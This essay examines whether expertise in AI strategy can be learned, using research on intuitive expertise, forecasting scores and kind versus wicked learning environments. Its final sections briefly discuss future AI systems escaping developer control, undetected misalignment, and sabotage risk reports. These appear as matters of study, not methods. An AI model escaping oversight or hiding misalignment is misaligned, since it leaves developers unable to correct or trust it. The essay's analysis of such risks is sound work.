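# Kind and Wicked Learning Environments and Judgment About AI Strategy

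## Why AI strategy decisions are hard to learn from

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, and AI governance is the work of shaping how companies and governments develop and use it. People in both fields have to decide how to use limited money, staff and political influence. Each decision rests on a strategy judgment, meaning a judgment about which course of action (a grant, a research agenda, a policy, a company's conduct) will improve the outcome of AI development.

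Psychologists have found that experience makes people's judgment trustworthy only under certain conditions, including regular patterns in the work and good feedback on it. People who make judgments about AI strategy get little good feedback. The results of their decisions may take years to appear and have many other causes, and nobody sees what would have happened under a different choice.

### Three decisions

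Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a staff member expected it to move about $1 billion in AI grants that year from its main partner, Good Ventures. Suppose a funder like this must choose between interpretability research, in which scientists try to work out what happens inside a neural network, and policy work, such as the studies of governance options that Coefficient Giving has invited proposals for.

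Experts have disagreed about this choice for years. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked which activity would most reduce the risk of catastrophe, six named interpretability, the most common answer, and two spoke against it. Seven stressed regulation as a way to prevent catastrophe, while two said they were unenthusiastic about it. Interpretability might let developers check a model for deception before releasing it, or neural networks might have no structure that people can understand. Regulation might force companies to test their models, or it might slow careful countries while reckless ones pull ahead. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the interviews date from the GPT-4 period, so the counts give only an early picture of the disagreement.

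A government, by contrast, has to decide whether to restrict exports of advanced AI chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2, 2026, describes two US camps. One, which includes the AI company Anthropic, holds that strict controls protect an American lead in computing power during a short and decisive period. The other holds that they push China to make its own chips sooner and waste the chance to keep it dependent on American ones. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, takes a position between them, arguing that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting US leadership.

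Rhodium Group estimated the ratio between the computing power installed in the US and the computing power available to Chinese firms in 2030, under two policies and two rates of growth in Chinese chip production:

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, transactional policy | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

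Strict enforcement widens the lead in both columns, if Chinese chip production grows at the same rate whatever the US does. Critics argue that US policy affects that rate. If they are fully right, the choice is between the top left cell and the bottom right one, and strict enforcement gains nothing by 2030. Supporters could reply that the earlier years matter more, since the same estimates put the ratio at 12 to 1 in 2027 under strict enforcement, double what it would otherwise be. An official who sees a ratio of 5 to 1 in 2030 will know which policy the US followed but will have to guess what ratio the other would have produced. People can also disagree about whether a lead in computing power makes the outcome of AI development better.

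In the third choice, a group of researchers who worry about AI risk is deciding whether to build frontier models, the most capable systems of their day. Doing so might show that a developer can be careful and still compete, or it might speed up a race in which everyone cuts corners. Concern about safety played some part in the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Five of McLean's interviewees thought it was probably bad that these companies existed, while one thought OpenAI's existence might be good overall.

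Judging AI strategy decisions well requires knowing a lot that nobody knows yet. In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, Nanda lists some of these unknowns: what future AI systems will be able to do, which companies will get there first, what governments will do, and how much developers will give up for safety. Nanda, an interpretability researcher, considers the lack of feedback a key reason why strategic thinking is hard. Experiments expose many of a researcher's bad ideas, but the same researcher may hold a bad idea about strategy indefinitely because they never see strong enough evidence against it.

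### A weather forecaster's day

A weather forecaster works under very different conditions from someone making decisions about AI strategy. On Monday evening the forecaster puts the chance of rain on Tuesday at 30 percent, and by Tuesday night everyone knows whether it rained. The forecaster then does the same for Wednesday, using the same kinds of observations and computer models. The forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, so comparing it with the outcome is a fair test of the forecast.

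Comparisons between rain forecasts and actual rainfall accumulate quickly. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) checked almost 13 million forecasts from three US providers against the rain observed at 734 stations over two years.

Even far fewer forecasts can reveal a bad habit. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, grouped 85 early forecasts by the probability the forecasters had stated. When they had put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more, it rained only half the time, and Brier concluded that they should adjust their scale. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, later found that US forecasters could state such probabilities reliably, though errors remained. In Bickel and colleagues' data, the National Weather Service's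 three-day forecasts for the warmer half of the year gave an average chance of rain of about 16 percent, but rain fell about 22 percent of the time, a gap that meteorologists can measure and correct for.

A funder cannot make the same grant 85 times and count the successes. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains that a forecast based on past events is reliable only to the extent that those events resemble the new one. For a coin toss, past experience is a very reliable guide. For car accidents, risk estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on the data used, which is good enough for an insurance company. For geopolitical events, analysts have to argue about which past cases count as similar. The arrival of advanced AI is even harder to forecast because it has no close precedent.

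### Scoring forecasts

People outside meteorology can recreate some of the weather forecaster's conditions by asking resolvable questions, which are questions about the future with a fixed date and agreed criteria for settling the answer. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which teams gave probabilities for hundreds of these questions. In one example from AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, contestants estimated the probability that a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill someone in 2013. Most of the events were between a month and a year ahead.

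A track record is a person's or an AI system's scored past forecasts on resolvable questions. Part of judging a track record is checking its calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Bickel and colleagues use a formal definition in which forecasts are calibrated if, for every probability *f* that the forecaster states, the event happens in a fraction *f* of those cases. For example, it should rain on 30 percent of the days for which the forecaster gave a 30 percent chance of rain. Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Where it rains on 22 percent of days, someone who says "22 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

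The Brier score takes account of both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × [(*p*₁ − *x*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *x*₂)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *x*ₙ)²]

Here *n* is the number of forecasts, each *p* is a stated probability, and each *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

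Suppose a forecaster estimates the chances of three events by June: 90 percent that a certain AI model will pass a benchmark (a standard test), 70 percent that a certain bill will become law, and 20 percent that a certain company will release a new model. The model passes the benchmark, the bill fails and the company releases nothing. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. Their sum is 0.54, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.18. Nearly all of the score comes from the bill, which the forecaster was fairly confident would become law.

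Brier's original formula adds up the gaps for both answers to a yes-or-no question. It therefore gives twice the number above and runs from 0 to 2. IARPA's tournament used this version, so readers need to know which formula each source used before comparing scores.

Brier also wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs, and the formula achieves this. If a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is *q* but states *p*, their expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so both exaggeration and excessive caution make the expected score worse.

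Superforecasters are forecasters selected for top accuracy in large tournaments. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won IARPA's contest. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the project put the top 2 percent of performers from the first year together in elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that these forecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions for two more years. If they had only been lucky in the first year, their accuracy would have fallen back toward the average.

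### Predicting an event and choosing an action

"Will model X pass benchmark Y by June?" is a resolvable question. Whether to fund a group of interpretability researchers is a strategy judgment about the effects of an action, so adding a deadline and clearer wording would not turn it into the same kind of question.

In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) use two decisions about rain to explain the difference between predicting an outcome and knowing what causes it. A person who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work needs only a good forecast, since umbrellas don't affect the weather. An official deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, and even an excellent record of forecasting rain wouldn't prove that someone knows this.

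The same distinction has a mathematical form. Let π be the payoff, *a* the action and *Y* the outcome. The effect on the payoff of changing the action is then the sum of two terms:

dπ/d*a* = ∂π/∂*a* + (∂π/∂*Y* × ∂*Y*/∂*a*)

The first term is the direct value of the action. It depends on what *Y* turns out to be, as the value of an umbrella depends on whether it rains, so estimating it requires prediction. The second term is the value of a change in the outcome multiplied by how much the action changes the outcome, so estimating it requires knowledge of cause and effect. This term is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain. A rain dance has no direct value, so its first term is zero.

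Some important decisions resemble the decision to carry an umbrella. Kleinberg and colleagues studied hip and knee replacements among patients on Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. Doctors understand the benefits of the operation well, but recovery takes months, so surgery makes sense only for patients who will live long enough to enjoy the result. About 4 percent of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. The researchers used earlier insurance claims to identify the tenth of patients at highest risk. In that group, 24 percent died in the same period, so better prediction alone would improve the choice of patients.

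Prediction is useful in AI strategy too. A good forecaster can help a funder time grants by estimating when AI systems will take over most research. But people make grants to change what happens, so estimating a grant's effect usually matters more. To do that, the funder has to compare what would happen with and without the grant. Without it, another donor might have paid, or the researchers might have done better work elsewhere. The grantee's findings might also help companies build more powerful systems sooner.

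Breaking the decision into smaller questions only partly helps. The funder could ask forecasters how likely Z is to publish a working method by 2028 with the grant and without it. Whatever the funder decides, one of those two forecasts will never be scored.

Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the decision maker knows the payoff function, meaning how good each combination of action and outcome would be. People in AI safety do not agree on one. Suppose two funders both expect that Z's work will make AI models easier to check and will bring more powerful models forward by six months. One may accept that trade-off and the other may reject it. Ajeya Cotra, one of McLean's interviewees, was willing to accept some acceleration in return for much better understanding and control. Because the two funders made the same forecast, no later event could show that one had forecast better.

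Funders do get some feedback. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* cites hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and more than a decade of observing their impact. Staff can see whether a grantee hired good people and finished the project. But to work out how much a grant changed, they have to compare the result with what would have happened without it, which no one can observe. For the largest risks, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) adds that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. It concludes that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to producing forecasts people can act on.

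Donors and officials still have to decide whose advice to take, and a forecasting track record is one of the few credentials that outsiders can check. Nanda argues that a related credential, success in research, is some evidence of good strategic thinking but far from sufficient. Forecasters have a different claim to trust, since they have been right about the kinds of political and technical events that strategists must also consider. But success on resolvable questions would justify trusting someone's strategy judgments only if it were a reason to trust them on what an action will change and whether the change is for the better, as well as on what will happen.

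## When expert intuition can be trusted

Gary Klein's school of psychologists studied experts' successes and Daniel Kahneman's studied their mistakes, and the two gave opposite impressions of experienced professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein set out to map their disagreements and found that they agreed on most of the important questions. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the work contains reliable clues and the expert has had a good chance to learn them.

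### Fire commanders and nurses

Klein's school, naturalistic decision making, grew out of research on chess. Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly picked out the most promising moves, while mediocre players often overlooked the best ones. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a chess master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces. This ability depends on the regularities of real games. Masters who glance at a position from a real game remember it better than novices do, but they have no such advantage when the pieces are placed at random (Larrick and Feiler, *Expertise in Decision Making*, 2015).

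Klein and colleagues studied how firefighting commanders make good decisions when they have no time to compare many alternatives. Most commanders thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to weigh two. A commander would recognize the type of fire, think of a response that suited it, and imagine carrying it out. If the response seemed likely to work, the commander gave the order. If it had a flaw, the commander tried to adjust it, and moved on to the next most plausible response only if adjusting it proved difficult. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making.

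Experts often cannot say which clues they are using. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a range of warning signs, some new to the medical and nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses from a second hospital, then created a course to teach new nurses the signs.

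### Clinicians and officer candidates

Kahneman's school, known as heuristics and biases, traces its skepticism about experts to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the judges had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study.

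Kahneman read the book in 1955, while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After field tests and an interview, he felt he could predict how well each candidate would do in training and eventually in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt as strongly as before that he understood each candidate. He named this the illusion of validity, meaning more confidence in a judgment than the accuracy of such judgments justifies.

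### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein start from Simon's account of intuition to explain why the nurses' intuitions were good and the officer assessments were not. In his account, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. A nurse recognizes that a baby is sick much as anyone recognizes that a friend looks tired.

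Skilled recognition requires an environment with adequate validity. Validity is how stably observable cues relate to later events or to the results of possible actions. A burning building probably shows signs before it collapses, so firefighting has fairly high validity. Picking individual stocks has almost none, because if public information showed that a stock was cheap, buyers would already have pushed up its price.

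Experts also need an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, through long practice with fast, clear feedback. Even veteran firefighters lack this opportunity when they face a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the structure's heat shielding. Practice and feedback don't help without valid cues, since someone who guesses coin tosses learns every result immediately and never improves. Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth describes a physician whose predictions of typhoid came true because he was spreading the disease with his unwashed hands.

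An environment can have high validity and still leave outcomes uncertain. A poker player who bets only with an 80 percent chance of winning will still lose about one hand in five. Kahneman and Klein nevertheless count poker as a high-validity game, because players can learn to identify favorable bets. They put warfare in the same class, arguing that the best moves reliably improve the chances of success.

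### Why confidence is a poor guide

People cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill or from a mental shortcut. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Princeton get the puzzle wrong, as do up to 90 percent at somewhat less selective ones. The wrong answer comes to mind so easily that many intelligent people never check it.

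Confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman said that people who can construct a simple and coherent story will feel confident however weak its basis in reality. Weak evidence is especially likely to make people overconfident when it is repetitive, because every piece agrees with the others. A donor who reads five essays in favor of a grant may feel surer after each one, even if all their information came from the same researcher.

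Lucky successes have a similar effect. Someone who takes a few reckless risks that happen to succeed may conclude that they have a gift for strategy, and their colleagues may agree. Larrick and Feiler report that people who say they are 90 percent confident in a prediction are typically right about 70 percent of the time. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise ignoring how sure an expert feels and examining the validity of the environment and the expert's history of learning it.

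### Which professions develop expertise

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that experts' competence depends on the task as well as on the person. Shanteau reviewed evidence on the performance of experienced people in many occupations:

| Performance | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
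| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks and poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Experts tended to do well where outcomes were predictable, experience was plentiful, feedback was good and the things they judged did not change. Shanteau thought this explained why researchers had disagreed about experts. Decision researchers had mainly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive researchers had mainly studied experts in static subjects such as physics. AI strategists have to judge how companies and governments will behave while the technology is changing, so their work is more like an intelligence analyst's than a grain inspector's.

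Later research supported Meehl's finding in a milder form. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. Each compared experts' predictions with mechanical predictions, made by a formula or another fixed procedure for combining the data. The mechanical predictions were better in 63 studies, the experts' in 8, and 65 showed no difference. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate.

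Much of the advantage that formulas have over experts comes from consistency. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. He built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that clinician weighted the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula used only its clinician's own weights, but applied them the same way every time.

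Kahneman and Klein don't think such results prove that experts are incompetent. People do worse than formulas mainly where the cues are weak, and the formulas often fail there too. A formula requires a reliable way to measure the outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change. Personal lending meets these requirements, and formulas have largely replaced loan officers in deciding on those loans. A funder choosing between interpretability research and policy work can't meet them, so it has to rely on people's judgment even if it is poor.

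### Fractionated expertise

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear in the last row of Shanteau's results because they have what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. They have skill at some of their profession's tasks and none at others, and the boundary is hard to see. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking the money a company is owed and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain and temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein believe most professions are like this.

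Their main example is a financial analyst who can judge whether a company will succeed but not whether its stock is underpriced, even though the analyst uses the same knowledge for both judgments. Larrick and Feiler explain that earnings, research spending and competition are useful cues to what a company is worth, but rival analysts study the same cues, and their trades move the stock price to reflect them. An analyst who correctly expects a chip company to double its sales will make no unusual profit if other investors already expect the same.

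Fractionated expertise helps create the illusion of validity. Professionals get plenty of feedback that supports their confidence in some tasks, usually short-term ones, and then feel equally confident about long-term judgments, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. Outsiders also have trouble telling which of a professional's judgments are skilled, so they may trust a successful AI researcher too much on strategy, as Nanda warns.

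### Warfare or long-term political forecasting?

Kahneman and Klein call warfare valid but uncertain, whereas they say that long-term political forecasting has close to zero validity. AI strategy resembles both.

An AI strategist, like a general, has limited resources and incomplete information, and other people will respond to each move. A general doesn't have to predict the course of a war to know that an army should protect its supplies. A funder may not know when very powerful AI will arrive or who will build it, but may still have good reason to back several independent research approaches instead of one. People have also watched companies and governments respond to incentives in other industries. If these regularities carry over to AI, some moves will reliably improve the odds of a good outcome, and strategists could in principle learn to recognize them.

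The outcome of AI development depends on a long chain of events that small accidents could redirect. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this kind of chance with Hitler, Stalin and Mao. If all three had been conceived as girls, the 20th century would have taken another course, but nobody can say which one. The future of AI may likewise depend on who happens to be running a company or a government at a critical moment. Kahneman and Klein also cite a study by Philip Tetlock in which, by their account, experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of newspaper readers.

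The classification of warfare is open to dispute. Soldiers can practice in exercises and study centuries of past battles, so an officer may well learn to sense an ambush. It is less clear whether leaders can learn to choose a plan that will win a war. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, Betts (2000) replied to ten arguments that military strategy is impracticable, but concluded that the prospects for carrying out any particular strategy successfully are weak at best. Choosing how to steer the development of AI is closer to planning a war than to spotting an ambush.

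Long-term political forecasting may have more validity than Kahneman and Klein thought. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, point out that Tetlock's earlier study presented no data on forecasts more than five years ahead. They scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons were more accurate than other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. Border specialists did not differ significantly from other forecasters, scoring 0.097 compared with 0.092.

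Even on borders, both groups did better than they would have by always forecasting the rate at which borders actually changed over the period. Kahneman and Klein had inferred from experts' failure to outperform novices that the environment was at fault. The border forecasts show that this inference can be wrong, because experts and other well-informed people may all be using the same valid cues. The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, which few people would say of AI.

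Business strategy may be a closer comparison than either. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Klein said that decisions about mergers, new markets and research investments lack high validity but have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. He suggested testing those intuitions by imagining how each option could go wrong. Kahneman was warier of intuition about unique problems and worried that executives overlook whole parts of a problem, such as what their competitors are doing. The two agree on the conditions for skilled intuition but disagree about how far to trust it in strategy.

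Validity probably varies across the parts of AI strategy, and is likely to be higher for whether a team will finish its project than for whether the project will improve the long-run outcome. Strategists lack an adequate opportunity to learn about the long-run question, whether AI strategy is like poker and warfare or has zero validity. Better feedback could train better strategists in the first case but would not help in the second.

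### Does explicit argument escape the conditions?

AI strategists could object that Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern intuition, while strategists write out their reasoning in essays and models. Writing out an argument does help, because critics can find the weak step and because, as Goldberg's formulas show, people's own weights work better when applied consistently. Strategists can also draw on what others have learned. Larrick and Feiler note that medical students begin with lessons from thousands of past studies instead of having to discover every treatment themselves.

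Someone still has to supply the premises and decide how much weight to give them. Suppose a funder thinks a grant will help prevent a catastrophe only if researchers develop a reliable test for deception in AI models, developers adopt it, and they then hold back the models that fail. If the funder puts the chances of these steps at 80, 70 and 80 percent, each assuming the previous steps succeed, the overall chance of success is about 45 percent. A colleague who puts them at 50, 40 and 50 percent gets 10 percent. The whole disagreement comes from the estimates for each step, which both people chose largely by feel.

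Careful reasoning can also pass on a bias without the reasoner noticing. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which researchers ask one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another group whether it costs more or less than $30,000. Both groups then estimate the average price. Kahneman and Klein would expect the two groups' estimates to differ by about $35,000. People work out the estimate deliberately, but the first question has already brought luxury cars or cheap ones to mind.

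It therefore makes sense to apply the conditions to each premise of a strategic argument separately. A premise about the cost of computing power may come from people with good data and regular feedback, while one about how governments will react to AI systems that do not yet exist usually comes from someone's intuition. Including that intuition in a formal argument does not make it more reliable.

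### Judging validity in advance

A harder objection is that nobody can be sure how valid an environment is until people have tried to learn it. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that validity can be hard to determine, and expert opinion about it has changed before. According to *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* (2008), the usual view 30 years earlier was that psychiatrists and psychologists could not predict which of their patients would become violent. By 2008 specialists generally regarded that view as false. Someone who had applied Kahneman and Klein's test in the 1970s might have dismissed a skill that people could acquire.

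When events are rare, even a direct test of expert intuition may be inconclusive. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* describes a study of clinicians' ratings of suicide risk, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The clinicians scored 0.73 for later suicide attempts but only 0.55 for deaths by suicide. The 95 percent confidence interval for deaths ran from 0.36 to 0.73, so the clinicians might have had no skill or a moderate amount. AI strategists have far fewer cases to learn from. They also can't easily use old predictions, because past long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to check, as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) found.

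Because of these difficulties, Kahneman and Klein's account can't be used to prove that good judgment about AI strategy is impossible. But the account requires an adequate opportunity to learn as well as validity, and outsiders can often check for that opportunity by asking what decisions a strategist has made, how many, and how soon the results became clear. Kahneman and Klein stress that unskilled intuitions are not always wrong, so a strategist without such practice may still be right. But a donor would need some other reason to believe the strategist, such as an argument whose premises the donor can check.

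## Kind and wicked learning environments

Robin Hogarth introduced the idea of a wicked learning environment in his 2001 book *Educating Intuition* with a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. Early in the 20th century, a physician at a New York hospital had a reputation for diagnosing typhoid in its early stages. He thought the first signs appeared on the tongue, so he felt patients' tongues before making his predictions, without washing his hands between patients. He had plenty of practice and clear feedback, but his patients fell ill because he was infecting them. Thomas considered him a more effective carrier than Typhoid Mary, a cook notorious for infecting the households she worked for.

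If the physician had recorded and scored his predictions, he would have had an excellent track record. But it wouldn't have shown whether he could recognize typhoid in a patient he hadn't touched.

*Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition* (Hogarth, 2002) defines the two kinds of environment by their feedback. In a kind environment, people receive accurate and timely feedback. In a wicked one, feedback is missing or misleading, and people can become confident in judgments that are wrong. Sometimes their own actions distort the feedback. Someone who smiles at an acquaintance and gets a smile back may conclude that the acquaintance likes them, but the acquaintance might not have smiled otherwise.

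### The learning setting and the target setting

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) made the distinction more precise in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* by separating the learning setting, L, where a person gathers experience, from the target setting, T, where the person uses it to make a prediction or a choice. An environment is kind if the information in L matches the information in T apart from random error, and wicked if the two differ systematically.

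Their main example is a personnel manager who uses a test to choose among job applicants. The manager has seen how past applicants' scores related to their performance at work (L) and must now predict how new applicants will perform (T). L and T can compare in six ways:

| Case | How L and T compare | What happens in the example | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | They match exactly | Test scores predict performance perfectly | Kind |
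| B | They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
| C | L lacks part of T | The manager hired only people who scored above 10, so has no data on how low scorers perform | Wicked |
| D | T contains only part of L | High scorers no longer apply, and the manager doesn't know it | Wicked |
| E | L and T overlap only partly, for systematic reasons | The people hired received special treatment that improved their performance | Wicked |
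| F | L and T have nothing in common | The manager judges applicants by their looks, which have nothing to do with performance | Wicked |

In case C, some of the rejected applicants might have been excellent, but the manager will never find out. Case D could arise if the local university has lowered its admission standards and no longer produces highly qualified graduates. A manager who expects the usual mix of applicants will then overrate the new ones. In case E, the people hired had excellent mentors, and the manager credits the test for what the mentors did. The typhoid physician also belongs in case E, because his examinations changed the patients he was learning from.

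People usually assume that L and T match. Hogarth and colleagues point out that this assumption takes little effort and that a rough answer is often good enough. Even someone who knows that L is incomplete may not know how to correct for the missing cases. *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2016) attributes many errors of inference to this assumption.

### Noise, low validity and wickedness

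Experience can fail to produce good judgment because of noise, low validity or a wicked learning environment. More experience helps with noise, but it may not help at all in a wicked environment.

Suppose the manager wants to know how well new employees will perform on average, and uses the average of *n* past employees as the estimate. Individual performance varies randomly with a standard deviation of σ. The past employees also had mentors, who raised their performance by *b* points, and the new employees won't have any. The expected squared error of the estimate is then:

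expected squared error = *b*² + σ²/*n*

Let σ be 20 points and *b* be 10 points. With four past employees, the expected squared error is 100 + 100 = 200, so the typical error is its square root, about 14 points. With 100 past employees, the expected squared error is 100 + 4 = 104, and the typical error is about 10 points. The typical error will never fall below 10 points, however many people the manager hires, because all of them had mentors. If none of them had had mentors, the same increase in experience would have cut the typical error from 10 points to 2. Hogarth and colleagues warn that larger samples might not help when a mismatch is partly systematic.

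Low validity means there is little to learn from the cues. If test scores have no relation to performance, among past applicants or new ones, a manager who hires enough people will discover that the test is useless, and this lesson will still hold for the next applicant. The environment is therefore kind by the two-settings definition, even though nobody can become an expert in it. Hogarth and colleagues accept that predictions may be worse in a very noisy version of case B than in case C.

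Conversely, a wicked environment can contain valid cues. Typhoid has symptoms that a doctor can learn to recognize, but the physician learned a false lesson instead. Case F is harder to separate from low validity, at least in the job example, because looks would be a useless cue in any setting. The difference is clearer when someone learns a rule that works in one place and applies it in another where nothing relevant is the same.

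If AI strategy has very little validity, good feedback would at least teach strategists to be modest. But in a wicked environment, a run of successes could make them more confident in a rule that will fail when they need it most.

### Wicked problems and ill-structured domains

Planners use "wicked" in an older, different sense. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, argued that science developed to deal with "tame" problems, while problems of social policy are "wicked." Nobody can describe a wicked problem definitively, and in a pluralistic society people don't agree on what the public good is or what is fair.

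The typhoid physician had a wicked learning environment but a fairly tame problem, since everyone agreed that patients should not get typhoid. City planners can be in the opposite position. They may learn exactly how much traffic a new road carries by counting the cars every day, while residents still disagree about whether the city should have built it.

AI strategy involves both difficulties. Even perfect feedback on a grant's effects would not settle a disagreement between funders who value those effects differently.

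Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* distinguishes wicked learning environments from ill-structured domains, where cases with the same name vary widely. For example, two heart attacks can look very different, whereas people solve a quadratic equation the same way every time. AI regulation is ill-structured because the term covers both limits on chip exports and safety tests for models, and a lesson about one may not apply to the other.

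People can still learn in an ill-structured domain if they find out how their decisions turned out. Some investors, for example, keep journals of their decisions to review later. A field with reliable patterns can also have a wicked learning environment. Commoncog quotes Hogarth's example of emergency room physicians, who rarely see the results of their treatment because patients go home to their own doctors or move to another ward.

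### More capable systems

Strategists want to use experience with the AI systems built so far to judge more capable systems, which may have opportunities that weaker ones lacked, such as a realistic chance of escaping their developers' control. If so, L lacks part of T, as in case C.

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it didn't know about. Misalignment means behavior or goals that conflict with what the developers intended. The company based this argument partly on its experience with earlier models. One limitation it listed was that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

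METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers explain that their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's own report, so it could not add much to the experience the company had described. If earlier models did no serious harm partly because they lacked the ability, years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence about future models than they may seem. Similarly, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

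How well case C fits depends on how much each new model differs from the last. If a new model differs only slightly from its predecessors, L contains nearly everything relevant and the environment is closer to case B. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope.

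Incidents also add to L. METR's president described some of them to the US Senate in September 2026 and discussed how to anticipate more (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A small failure by today's AI agents may show people what a larger one would look like. A pessimist could reply that very capable systems will behave so differently that some of the old lessons will become false. L and T would then overlap only partly, as in case E, or have nothing in common, as in case F.

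### Lessons from slower years

A strategist who has worked on AI since 2022 may have learned that safety researchers have time to study one model before the next arrives. If development has since sped up, the strategist learned this from cases that differ from current ones, like the manager in case D whose applicants changed.

OpenAI's data on pretraining loss provide an example. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and loss measures how poorly it does so. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Someone who averaged three years at the old pace with nine months at the new one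 would expect a fall of about 0.049 a year, less than a third of the recent pace.

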